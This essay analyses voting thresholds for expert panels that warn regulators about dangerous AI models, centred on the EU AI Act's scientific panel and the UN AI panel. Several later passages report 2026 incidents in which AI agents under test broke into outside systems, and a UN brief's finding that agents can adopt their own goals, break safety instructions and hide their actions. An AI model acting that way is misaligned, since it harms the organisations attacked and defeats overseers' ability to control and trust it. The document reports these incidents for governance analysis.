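# Minority-trigger rules for launching investigations into dangerous AI models

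## What a minority trigger is and what it is meant to do

A minority trigger is a rule that lets fewer than half of a body's members start a procedure, such as an inquiry, even if the other members object. Parliaments, courts and international organisations have long had such rules. They now matter for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to ask outside experts to watch frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and to warn a regulator when one looks dangerous. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to do this. Any such panel needs a threshold, the number of members who must support a warning before the panel sends it. The usual notation is k of n, so 20 of 60 means that any 20 of the 60 members can act.

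### Twenty of sixty

Suppose a panel of 60 considers a new model. Twenty members think it is dangerous, 15 disagree, and 25 are unsure. Under a one-third rule, the warning goes out and the other 40 members cannot stop it. Under majority rule, the outcome depends on who is counted, because 20 is a majority of the 35 members who took a position but not of the full panel.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule examines this ambiguity in legislatures and courts in *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005). He points out that a voting rule needs both a fraction and a base to which the fraction applies, and that the base can be all members, the members present, or the votes cast. For the panel of 60, the choice of base determines the outcome.

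| Rule | Votes needed | Do the 20 succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of members | 31 | No |
| Majority of those present, if the 25 attend and abstain | 31 | No |
| Majority of those present, if the 25 stay away | 18 | Yes |
| Majority of votes cast, if the 25 abstain | 18 | Yes |
| One third of members | 20 | Yes |

A majority of members means more than half of everyone on the panel, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote. A majority of votes cast counts only the people who vote. The choice between these two rules can matter more than the choice between a threshold of a half and one of two thirds. In Vermeule's example, a body of 100 splits 40 in favour and 20 against, with 40 absent or abstaining. The measure would pass under a rule requiring two thirds of votes cast, but fail under a rule requiring a majority of members.

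So the 25 unsure experts decide the outcome under every version of majority rule, sometimes just by whether they turn up. The warning wins on votes cast, but if just five of the 25 vote no, the count is 20 to 20 and the warning normally fails. The one-third rule is the only one in the table under which their doubt has no effect.

Whether that is good depends on what the 20 are asking for. The trigger is the decision to investigate, as when a panel asks the regulator to demand a company's test results. The verdict is the later decision on what to do about the findings, such as a regulator's order to withdraw the model.

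A panel can make two kinds of error at the trigger stage. It can fail to raise an alert about a dangerous model (a missed warning), or it can raise one about a model that turns out not to pose the suspected danger (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold makes missed warnings rarer and false alarms more common. False alarms are easier to correct because they go on to the verdict stage, where people with better evidence can overturn them, though this takes an inquiry. After a missed warning, nobody looks at the model again unless new evidence turns up or an accident happens.

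### Vermeule's account of submajority rules

The general theory of rules like the one-third rule comes from a companion paper, *Submajority Rules*. In it, Vermeule (2005) observes that scholars have written a great deal about supermajority rules, which let a minority block change, and very little about rules that let a minority bring it about. His definition of a submajority rule, which Ekeli (2009) quotes in *Constitutional Experiments*, has three parts. The rule empowers a minority of a size fixed in advance. It lets that minority change the status quo, which distinguishes it from a veto or a filibuster. And it does so "regardless of the distribution of other votes". This last part excludes the 20–15 win on votes cast, because there a third of the members get their way only as long as the others don't vote.

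Vermeule's examples are mostly American. The Journal Clause of the US Constitution (FindLaw's text) lets one fifth of the members present in a chamber force a recorded vote, which makes each member's position public. In the Senate, that is 20 members when all 100 are present and 11 when only a quorum of 51 is. Sixteen senators can file a petition to close debate. Committee minorities in the House can call witnesses, and under the Seven Member Rule a minority of certain committees can require the executive branch to hand over information. Four of the nine Supreme Court justices can put a case on the court's agenda. Outside government bodies, a set share of a state's voters can put a question on the ballot or force a recall election.

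The House discharge rule, one of the best-known cases on the list, lets members pull a bill out of a committee that is not acting on it. Niskanen Center's *Making the Rules of the House* dates the rule to June 1910 and gives the requirement as 218 signatures, a majority of today's 435 members. Vermeule counts it as a submajority rule only for the periods when fewer signatures were enough, and notes that this was no longer so when he wrote.

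Nearly everything on the list is a step in a procedure. Vermeule observes that submajority rules are rarely or never used for final decisions such as passing a law, and Ekeli adopts this point for his own proposals. One reason is that the majority could reverse such decisions. If 20 experts could order a model off the market, the other 40 could put it back the next day, and the 20 could then remove it again. Vermeule disputes the common assumption that this danger makes minority decisions chronically unstable, and he points to two remedies. Other rules or norms can protect the minority's decision, or the designers can reserve submajority rules for decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing information to the public. An inquiry fits the second remedy fairly well once the panel has seen a company's test results, because a vote can't undo what the panel has learned. Until then, a majority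 with the power to close the inquiry can still do so.

### When two minorities want opposite things

The other reason is that two minorities could make contradictory demands. If 20 members are enough to act, one group of 20 could demand that the regulator restrict a model while a different group demands that it leave the model alone.

In voting theory, a group of members is winning if it can carry a proposal by itself, and losing otherwise. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (Kurz, 2014) calls a rule proper if everyone outside a winning group always forms a losing one, and strong if everyone outside a losing group always forms a winning one. With a threshold of k of n, the smallest winning group has k members and leaves n − k outside. The rule is therefore proper only if n − k is smaller than k, which means k must be more than half of n. No minority trigger is proper,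 and with a threshold of 20 of 60, the panel can contain three separate winning groups at once.

A majority threshold of 31 out of 60 is proper but not strong, because neither side can carry a decision in a 30–30 split. Although that deadlock preserves existing law in a legislature, on a panel whose job is to warn, it means no warning about a model that half the experts consider dangerous. With an even number of members, no threshold is both proper and strong, and with an odd number, only a bare majority is.

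A voting rule that is not proper, meaning that two separate groups can each have enough votes to win, does damage when, as Kurz puts it, someone logically inverts the proposal. A minority trigger leaves little room for this. No inquiry starts if fewer than 20 members sign, so the other 40 have no opposing motion to pass. Two minorities can request inquiries into different models. They can also request an inquiry into the same model, one group expecting to confirm the danger and the other hoping to clear the company, and a single inquiry will serve both.

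Investigations compete for staff and time, so an AI panel with a low threshold could swamp a small regulator. Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* raises a similar worry about a proposed constitutional amendment that would let a quarter of either chamber of Congress force both chambers to vote on a new federal regulation. The most extreme members of both parties might object to every rule they disliked, and Congress would face far more votes than it has time for.

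The difficulty also returns in full if a demand for an inquiry triggers anything beyond the inquiry itself. If a company may not release a model while an inquiry is open, for example, twenty members can keep the model off the market for months, which is in effect a verdict. To protect future generations, Ekeli's own scheme would likewise let one third of a legislature delay a bill until after the next election. Ekeli concedes in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (2016) that a minority with no interest in future generations might use the delay in the hope of blocking a bill it dislikes.

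### Making the majority answer

On Vermeule's account, a minority trigger lets the minority make the majority take a position. A majority that wants to avoid a question usually can, either by keeping it off the committee's schedule or by having enough members stay away on the day. In a passage that Ekeli quotes, Vermeule argues that a submajority rule can prevent this and force a "highly visible, ultimate substantive decision". The minority may well lose, but the majority has to decide openly and needs reasons it can defend in public, where a private bargain might otherwise have been enough.

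On the panel of 60, a majority-of-members rule lets the 25 unsure experts block an inquiry without ever saying that the model is safe. Each of them can claim to be too busy or to want to suspend judgment. Jeremy Bentham, whom Vermeule quotes, called it "demi-prevarication" when legislators stayed away from awkward votes. Under a one-third rule the inquiry goes ahead, and whoever decides the verdict must then say yes or no with the evidence in front of them.

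A minority can also change what the majority has to deal with by getting new facts released, because majorities choose their agenda based on what they and the public know. Ekeli adds that people who expect a minority to challenge them will think beforehand about how to justify themselves to it, and may drop a proposal they could not defend. Similarly, a company might test a model more carefully before release if it knows that 20 sceptical experts can open its files.

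The accountability argument depends on publicity, which limits how far it applies to expert panels. If a panel's warnings stay confidential, only the regulator sees them. Vermeule himself argues that letting voters hide behind an abstention can be desirable when interest groups, rather than the public at large, are watching them. Some AI experts depend on AI companies for research access, funding or their next job, so a rule that puts 20 names on a warning may deter the people it needs. The argument is also only about incentives, so it gives a reason to expect better behaviour from majorities but no estimate of how much better.

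### The case for majority rule

There are good arguments for letting the majority decide whether to investigate. The first is that majority rule gives equal weight to votes on either side. Vermeule's *The Moral Force of Majority Rule* explains Kenneth May's proof that, given two technical conditions, only majority rule treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike. A minority trigger still treats all voters alike, but it favors investigating. If 20 of 60 experts can launch an investigation, 20 votes in favor outweigh 40 against. An expert chosen for the same competence as her colleagues may fairly ask why her considered judgment that a model is safe should count half as much as a colleague's vote to investigate.

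Another argument for majority rule concerns accuracy. In Vermeule's summary, the Condorcet jury theorem holds that majority rule is the method most likely to reach the right answer, provided that there is one and that the average voter does at least a little better than guessing. On this view, when 40 of 60 specialists see no reason for concern, there is most likely none.

A decision made by a minority may also lack authority. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Five to Four* (2014) that the losing side must be able to accept a decision because of how the body reached it, even while thinking it wrong. A company that has to hand over confidential documents because 20 experts prevailed over 40 will find that hard. The regulator may hesitate as well, since people still care which side had more votes, whatever the formal rule is. Vermeule describes a US Senate vote on an immigration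 bill that needed a supermajority to proceed and got 46 votes against 53. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, who had brought the bill to the floor, complained of obstruction, and opponents replied that it had not even won a majority. Critics could say the same of a warning signed by 20 of 60 experts. Over time, the rule itself may come under pressure. In *The Force of Majority Rule*, Vermeule revives the view of the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen that settled majorities get their way on great national questions whatever the constitution says, and that rules made to restrain them are abandoned or lose their effect. The analogy is loose, because a panel's majority does not have the force of a national electorate behind it, but a government that finds a minority trigger irritating can usually amend it.

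Finally, majority rule protects a body from a determined faction. Vermeule imagines a chamber of 100 in which only 51 members attend and 26 of them pass a measure that the full chamber would have rejected by 74 to 26. Requiring a majority of all members prevents this. Under a minority trigger, an organised group can act even when its opponents are present. Twenty experts who share a school of thought, or who favour one company's rival, could call for inquiries as often as they liked.

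### The case against it

These arguments are at their strongest for verdicts. They weaken, to different degrees, when the question is only whether to look.

The argument that majorities judge more accurately is weakened the most. The jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently, which experts who have all read the same company's test report do not quite do. It also considers only how often the vote is right, so it treats a missed warning and a false alarm as equally bad. If one does far more harm than the other, the best threshold moves away from a half, by an amount that depends on the harm from each error and on how reliable the experts are. Waldron also doubts that a vote among experts proves much when the count is close. He thinks four dentists out of five may be persuasive but five justices out of nine are not, since nothing about expertise makes it clear whether the five or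 the four are more likely to have erred. Even about the dentists, he asks in a footnote who would not be curious about what the fifth one knows. The case for a minority trigger rests mostly on that curiosity, because one expert's dissent is a poor reason to act against the majority's advice but quite a good reason to ask questions, and dissent by a third of a panel is a much better one.

Equal weight is a more serious matter, but its usual basis in elections is the equality of citizens, which doesn't apply here. Waldron finds it hard to construct a similar argument for unelected judges, and the same difficulty arises for appointed experts, who represent nobody and whose votes matter as evidence about the model. A majority-of-members rule also favors not investigating. In the panel of 60, it counts the 25 members who said they were unsure as votes against an investigation, although uncertainty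 about a possibly dangerous model is, if anything, a reason to investigate.

Defenders of minority triggers answer objections about authority and faction by pointing to how little power the minority gets. Ekeli answers the charge of illegitimacy by keeping majority rule for every final decision. Vermeule makes a similar point about appeal courts, where a minority of judges can force a case to be reheard but the majority still decides it. To prevent abuse, Ekeli would require the minority to present a credible initial case of harm and would let a court reject demands made for tactical reasons. He also relies on voters to punish legislators who misuse the power. An expert panel has no voters, so it would have to rely more on the other two safeguards. Neither safeguard spares the company and the regulator the cost of an inquiry that finds nothing, even when the majority was right to oppose it.

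## How expert bodies can warn about AI models today

Twenty of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel can ask for a company's documents, but it takes 31 to send the regulator a formal warning about a model. Both numbers follow from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel and filled in details that the AI Act had left open. In the earlier example, where 20 members think a model is dangerous, 15 disagree and 25 are unsure, the 20 might get questions put to the company, but they would need to win over 11 of the unsure members to send a warning.

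The warning goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission chooses the panel's members from applicants, for renewable two-year terms. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. At most 12 members can come from outside these countries, too few to reach 20 by themselves. The Commission also chose no more than three people from any one country, so any 20 members come from at least seven countries. These quotas make a national bloc unlikely, but they don't prevent a bloc of like-minded researchers.

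### What an alert is for

The panel's formal, reasoned warning is called a qualified alert. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or if a model appears to belong in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. Providers of models in that category have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

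A model belongs in that category if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also decide to add a model based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users. An alert on the second ground may lead to such a decision, so it is mainly useful for a model that falls below the computing threshold but performs like those above it.

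"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence. A member can vote for an alert without believing that the model is dangerous, and many of the 25 unsure experts could honestly do so. But the number of votes required can offset this low standard, since a panel split 30–30 still issues no alert.

After an alert, the Commission can use its powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. Article 91 lets it send the provider a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and it may appoint members of the panel to do the testing. Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider, which can ultimately include taking the model off the market.

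The Commission does not need an alert to do these things. In October 2026 it sent requests for information to two companies, and nothing it has published suggests that an alert came first. An alert mainly adds a deadline. The regulation gives the AI Office two weeks after an alert to decide whether to use any of these powers, whereas it could leave a concern raised in a meeting unanswered for months. If the office acts, the panel's secretariat must appoint a rapporteur (the member who leads a piece of work) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures, so the panel keeps some role in the case.

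An alert probably also helps an official who wants to open a case against a large company, because the official can cite a reasoned warning from most of 60 independent experts. This is the only benefit that depends on majority support, since a two-week deadline would be just as useful to 20 worried members as to 31.

### From a first suspicion to a vote

Article 7(2) of the regulation lets any members decide "at any time" to prepare an alert on their own initiative. It sets no minimum number of members, and nobody has to approve the drafting. They would do the work unpaid, though, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

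Three members can ask the Chair for a hearing, at which the panel gathers evidence from companies, researchers or other interested parties. The Chair decides whether to ask the secretariat to organise it. A hearing is potentially the most public step a small group of members can trigger, because the Commission must publish who took part and the conclusions reached. However, the regulation gives the panel no power to summon anyone, so a company that wants to withhold evidence can stay away.

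One third of the panel's members can authorise a rapporteur to ask the AI Office to request information. Under Article 18, the panel can issue an alert only if "at least a simple majority of the members" support it. The majority is calculated from the whole membership, so in an ordinary vote abstentions and absences count against the alert.

| Step | Members needed, with all 60 seats filled | What can still stop it |
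|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert (Art. 7(2)) | No minimum | Nothing |
| Ask for a hearing (Art. 7(5)) | 3 | The Chair may decline |
| Ask for a request for information (Art. 15) | 20, and a rapporteur already appointed | The AI Office may refuse |
| Issue a qualified alert (Art. 18) | 31 | The AI Office may close it |

The number of members needed for each step can fall when seats are vacant. If three members resigned and the Commission had not yet replaced them, 19 members could authorise a request for information and 29 could issue an alert.

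The AI Office must decide on an alert within two weeks of receiving a complete one, but it can delay this deadline. At any time before it decides, it may ask for further information, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask. The Office then either launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or closes the alert. Before launching a measure, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

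### Why 20 members cannot force a request

The one-third rule is a minority trigger within the panel, since 20 members can make a request that the other 40 can't block. But the request only guarantees that the AI Office will assess whether to do what they ask.

The first obstacle, before any vote, is that only a rapporteur can make the request, and only for a task they already have. The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints rapporteurs. Under Article 7, the Commission does so in consultation with the Chair. Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Under either article, 20 worried members cannot appoint a rapporteur themselves.

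This matters most for members who are preparing an alert on their own initiative. Alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's official tasks, so the Commission may, but need not, appoint a rapporteur for it. Without a rapporteur, the members cannot request the company's test results. They must then persuade enough colleagues to reach 31 votes using only public information, and some of the 25 unsure experts may be unsure because they have not seen those results.

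A rapporteur with 20 supporters must next satisfy the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. Under the regulation, the rapporteur must show that a refusal "will prevent" them from carrying out the task, not just that the documents would help, and the request may not cover more material than the task needs. The Office must take the company's trade secrets into account. If it agrees with the request, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, which would send the demand, but the regulation does not require it to.

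If the company hands over the documents, the AI Office gives access only to the rapporteur and the two contributors, for a limited time, and can withhold access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. The rest of the 20 supporters, and the 25 members who were unsure, would have to rely on what those three can tell them.

Each of these filters has a reason. A frontier model's test results and security arrangements are valuable to competitors and hackers, and a leak becomes more likely as more people hold them. The Office would also have to deal with the answers, so it has an interest in keeping requests narrow. If it refuses a request, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions, so it would have to explain to the member states if it kept turning down well-argued requests.

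The 20 members therefore have a right to a reasoned answer. Oddly, the majority does not, because no provision requires the Office to explain why it closes an alert that 31 or more members have backed.

### How the threshold came down to a majority

The Commission first proposed a stricter rule. It published a draft of the regulation for consultation in October 2024 (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act secondary legislation*, 2025), and Article 17(1) of the draft required a qualified majority of the members for an alert. A qualified majority is larger than a simple majority and is often set at two thirds, which would have meant 40 of the 60 members.

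The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the panel should need only a simple majority, not a qualified one, to issue an alert. It argued mainly that a qualified majority was an unnecessarily high bar, because an alert does not automatically lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk. It feared that the panel would fail to pass on important information for lack of votes. It also argued that a simple majority would still show consensus, make deadlock and long deliberation less likely, and suit a fast-changing technology that calls for precaution.

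The final text, adopted in March 2025, requires a simple majority. The text includes no explanation of why the European Commission dropped the higher figure, so it's unclear whether the Institute persuaded the Commission. In recital 10, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, the Commission justifies requiring a majority by citing "the relevance and possible implications of a qualified alert" for a provider.

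The Institute stressed how little an alert does by itself, while the Commission stressed how much could follow, so they drew opposite lessons from the consequences of an alert. The Institute has the better case on the immediate consequences. An alert requires the AI Office to make a decision but does not require the company to do anything. A request for information burdens the company more directly, yet one third of the members is enough to ask for one.

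The Commission's position is easier to defend when one considers what an alert can lead to. A request for information serves one defined task and produces some documents, whereas an alert declares a named model suspect and may be the first step towards extra legal duties or a ban. A company might reasonably want more than a third of the experts to support an alert. Still, the AI Office has to take each of those later steps itself, using evidence it can gather after the alert. The possible harm to the company is therefore a stronger reason for care in those later steps than for making alerts hard to issue.

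The Institute's argument that alerts should be easier to issue because they bind nobody would also have supported a lower threshold than the majority it asked for, such as a third of the members. The Institute chose a majority because it wanted alerts to express a consensus, which suggests that it saw an alert as the panel's collective opinion. A warning from a third of the panel would instead mean to the regulator that a substantial group of experts sees a danger and the rest are not convinced.

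The AI Act's wording leaves some room for alerts from a minority of the panel. Article 68, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, calls for rules under which "the scientific panel and its members" can issue alerts. This could mean that the legislators expected some alerts to come from members acting without a majority. The Commission's version of the rules gives individual members a role in preparing alerts but leaves the decision to issue them to the panel. That is also a natural reading, since Article 90 gives the power to the panel.

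The Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts with the names of the model and provider removed, along with a summary of the AI Office's decision on each one, but the final regulation requires neither. It requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but not its alerts. If the AI Office closes an alert, the public may never learn that there was one. This weakens the accountability argument for minority triggers. It also addresses part of the Commission's concern about providers, because an unpublished alert does little harm to a company's reputation unless somebody leaks it.

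### When silence counts as a yes

The regulation sets how many members must support an alert but leaves how they express that support to the panel's rules of procedure. Those rules must cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, someone circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted unless members object in time.

A silence procedure could reverse the result of a majority vote on a panel with many undecided members. By doing nothing, the 25 unsure experts defeat the alert in an ordinary vote of all members but help to pass it in a silence procedure, where its 15 opponents would have to speak up. The result depends on how many objections are enough to stop the text. If it takes 30, the alert passes. If one is enough, every member has a veto, and the panel presumably goes back to an ordinary vote, in which the alert fails.

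It is unclear whether the panel may count members' silence as approval of an alert. Article 18 requires a decision by a majority of the members, so a company challenging an alert could argue that members who never answered an email have not decided anything. The panel might reply that its rules told members in advance how their silence would be counted. A careful drafter would state in the text whether silence counts.

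The panel's rules of procedure should cover how it votes on an alert, and the regulation requires the secretariat to publish them. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members and links to their declarations of interest, confidentiality and commitment, but it doesn't include the rules. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how the panel would vote.

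The panel adopts these rules by a majority of its members, but the secretariat must propose them and agree to them. This gives the AI Office a say in how the experts who advise it conduct their votes. The rules can add detail to the procedure for alerts, but they can't lower the threshold below a majority, because the regulation sets that as the minimum. To lower the minimum, the Commission would have to amend the regulation, but the Act wouldn't need to change.

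### What the panel has done so far

Applications to join the panel closed in September 2025, but the European Commission did not announce the 60 members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members then nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, shortly after reports that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own model had attacked three organisations during testing.

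On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed these incidents, the growing difficulty of monitoring what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office was preparing for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

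This is the most influence the panel is known to have had, and it seems to have come without a vote. The Commission describes the requests as the AI Office's own, with questions added by the panel, and mentions no rapporteur with 20 supporters. When the regulator already wants to act, experts can tell it what to ask. The thresholds matter when the regulator doesn't want to act, or when panel members disagree about whether there is anything to ask. Neither situation has yet arisen in public.

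The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. In the morning, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and members could propose their own topics. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their first work on model testing, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This work is mostly preparatory. The one-third right will be useful in any of these areas only once the Commission has appointed a rapporteur for a task in that area.

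The European Commission's account of the meeting mentions neither an alert nor a vote on one. This is fairly good evidence that the panel has not issued any alerts, although the Commission is not obliged to publish them. An alert would have added little in this case, because its main effect is to make the AI Office decide within two weeks whether to act, and the Office was already acting.

The Commission has not opened a formal investigation either. In early December a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including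 Stuart Russell call on the Commission to use the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. A panel that needs the regulator's permission to see company documents also has difficulty checking what companies declare.

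It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the two companies' incidents, because the Act exempts research and both happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that people familiar with the Commission's plans had told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. If the exemption covers a model that is still in testing, 31 votes might produce an alert that the AI Office has no power to act on.

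### The United Nations panel

The United Nations also has a scientific panel, with nearly opposite powers. It can publish warnings when it sees fit but can't start any official procedure. The UN General Assembly (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. They can also issue shorter thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The panel's *FAQ* describes it as an early-warning system that will not set rules or enforce standards.

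The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so a worried member needs to convince only the other members, but it is unclear how many. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should decide its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, one speaker urged them to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to make these procedures public, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The FAQ covers how members declare their interests but not voting or dissent. Outsiders can't tell whether 21 of the 40 members could publish a brief over the objections of the other 19, or a single objector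 could hold it up.

Whatever the rule is, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still published its first brief fairly quickly. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out in an unedited advance version on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The panel had no access to confidential files and drew on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the testing organisation METR and wider research.

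The brief's main finding is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two explanations of what went wrong. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

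Some of that restraint comes from the panel's mandate. It may also allow 40 people from every region to publish together. A member who blames poor security and one who blames the training methods can both accept a text that contains both explanations, without voting on what a regulator should do. The press release mentions no disagreement, perhaps because there was none or because the wording accommodated it. An alert to the AI Office leaves less room to accommodate disagreement, because the panel issuing it can express uncertainty in its reasons but must still decide whether to send it.

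Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, sits on both the UN panel and the EU panel. As co-chair of the UN panel, he could help publish a warning that every government can read. On the EU panel, he has one of the 31 votes needed to send a warning. The public may never see that warning, but it would go to an office that can demand documents and impose penalties. The UN panel published its brief before the EU panel held its special meeting, which is some evidence, though from only one brief, that public warnings are easier to issue when they don't commit anyone to act.

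Other designs give a minority a formal role. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let a working group warn the public before the whole panel agreed, by releasing urgent reports as preliminary drafts once the group itself approved them. An advisory council could have added dissenting footnotes to the annual report, with approval by two thirds if consensus failed. The principles for another international report on AI safety also let its authors note dissenting views where differences persist, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*.

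The EU regulation has no equivalent. If 20 members vote for an alert and lose, they have no right to send the AI Office a dissenting opinion. They can still raise the matter at a meeting, ask for a hearing or write an article. But members must keep confidential what they learn through the panel's work, and the Commission can dismiss those who do not. A defeated minority can therefore take its case to the newspapers if it rests on public evidence. If the case rests on a company's confidential test results, the minority can take it only to the AI Office, and has no formal right to a decision.

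## What missed warnings and false alarms cost

A needless request for information probably costs the AI Office and the company about €200,000 together, whereas a needless order to take a leading model off the European market could cost several hundred million euros. The cost of a false alarm therefore depends on how far the process goes before someone finds the model is safe. The harm from a missed warning is harder to estimate. The AI breaches of 2026 seem to have done limited damage, but a more capable model that escaped control in the same way could do far more.

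The Commission has not published what any of these steps costs, so the estimates of staff time and money below are rough. Each comes with its assumptions so that a drafter can substitute better ones.

### The price of each step

An alert first takes up specialists' time, and the AI Office has little to spare. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began in August, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament the whole office had more than 140 people, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

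The office has had trouble growing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that it planned to hire another 53 people, though some of them would run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million the UK's AI Security Institute started with, and reports that at least two of the office's staff left for the institute within a year. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

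Suppose each of the 36 specialists works 44 weeks a year and costs €150,000 a year, including overheads. The unit then has about 1,600 person-weeks a year, at roughly €3,400 each.

| Step | AI Office time | Main costs to others | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the alert | 6 person-weeks (€20,000) | Panel members' unpaid time | Yes, unless the alert leaks |
| Request for information | 15 person-weeks (€50,000) | Company's lawyers and engineers, perhaps €100,000 | Mostly |
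| Evaluation of the model | 60 person-weeks (€200,000) | Outside testers, computing and company support, perhaps €300,000 | Yes, unless secrets leak |
| Order restricting the model | 100 person-weeks or more (€340,000) | Lost sales, perhaps €250 million a month | Only in part |

The figure for reading an alert assumes three people work on it for the full two weeks the regulation allows. At that rate, ten alerts a year would take about 4% of the unit's time.

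Some evidence suggests that requests for information take little of the regulator's staff time. The AI Office sent its first ones on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, according to an Agence Europe headline linked in Soares's (2026) *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. If all 36 specialists had spent those three weeks only on the requests, each request would have taken less than four person-weeks. But they may have started earlier, and much of the text was presumably standard. A request about one suspicious model needs its own questions, and staff have to check the answers, so 15 person-weeks seems a fairer guess.

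A formal request probably costs the company more than the regulator. The company faces fines of up to 3% of global turnover if it doesn't comply, or about $1 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue of about $33 billion, so its lawyers will check every answer. Some of the work may already be done, since Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient before sending formal requests. The company's reputation is also at some risk. Virkkunen did not name the two companies when she spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October, but Euronews named them the same day.

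### Testing a model and taking it off the market

An evaluation takes more work because people have to design tests, run them and interpret the results. Its length is hard to predict because the Commission's draft rules on evaluations let it be decided case by case. Uuk (2026) criticises this gap in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, arguing that evaluators do more thorough work when they have access for longer. The 60 person-weeks in the table are equivalent to five people working for 12 weeks.

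Computing is probably a small part of what an investigation costs. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of tasks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Tests of dangerous abilities can take much longer, but skilled people are still likely to be the main expense, and they are scarce. The AI Office selected just 20 organisations to take part in its July workshop on what to require of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Uuk considers the pool so small that he would let evaluators come straight from jobs at AI companies until August 2028.

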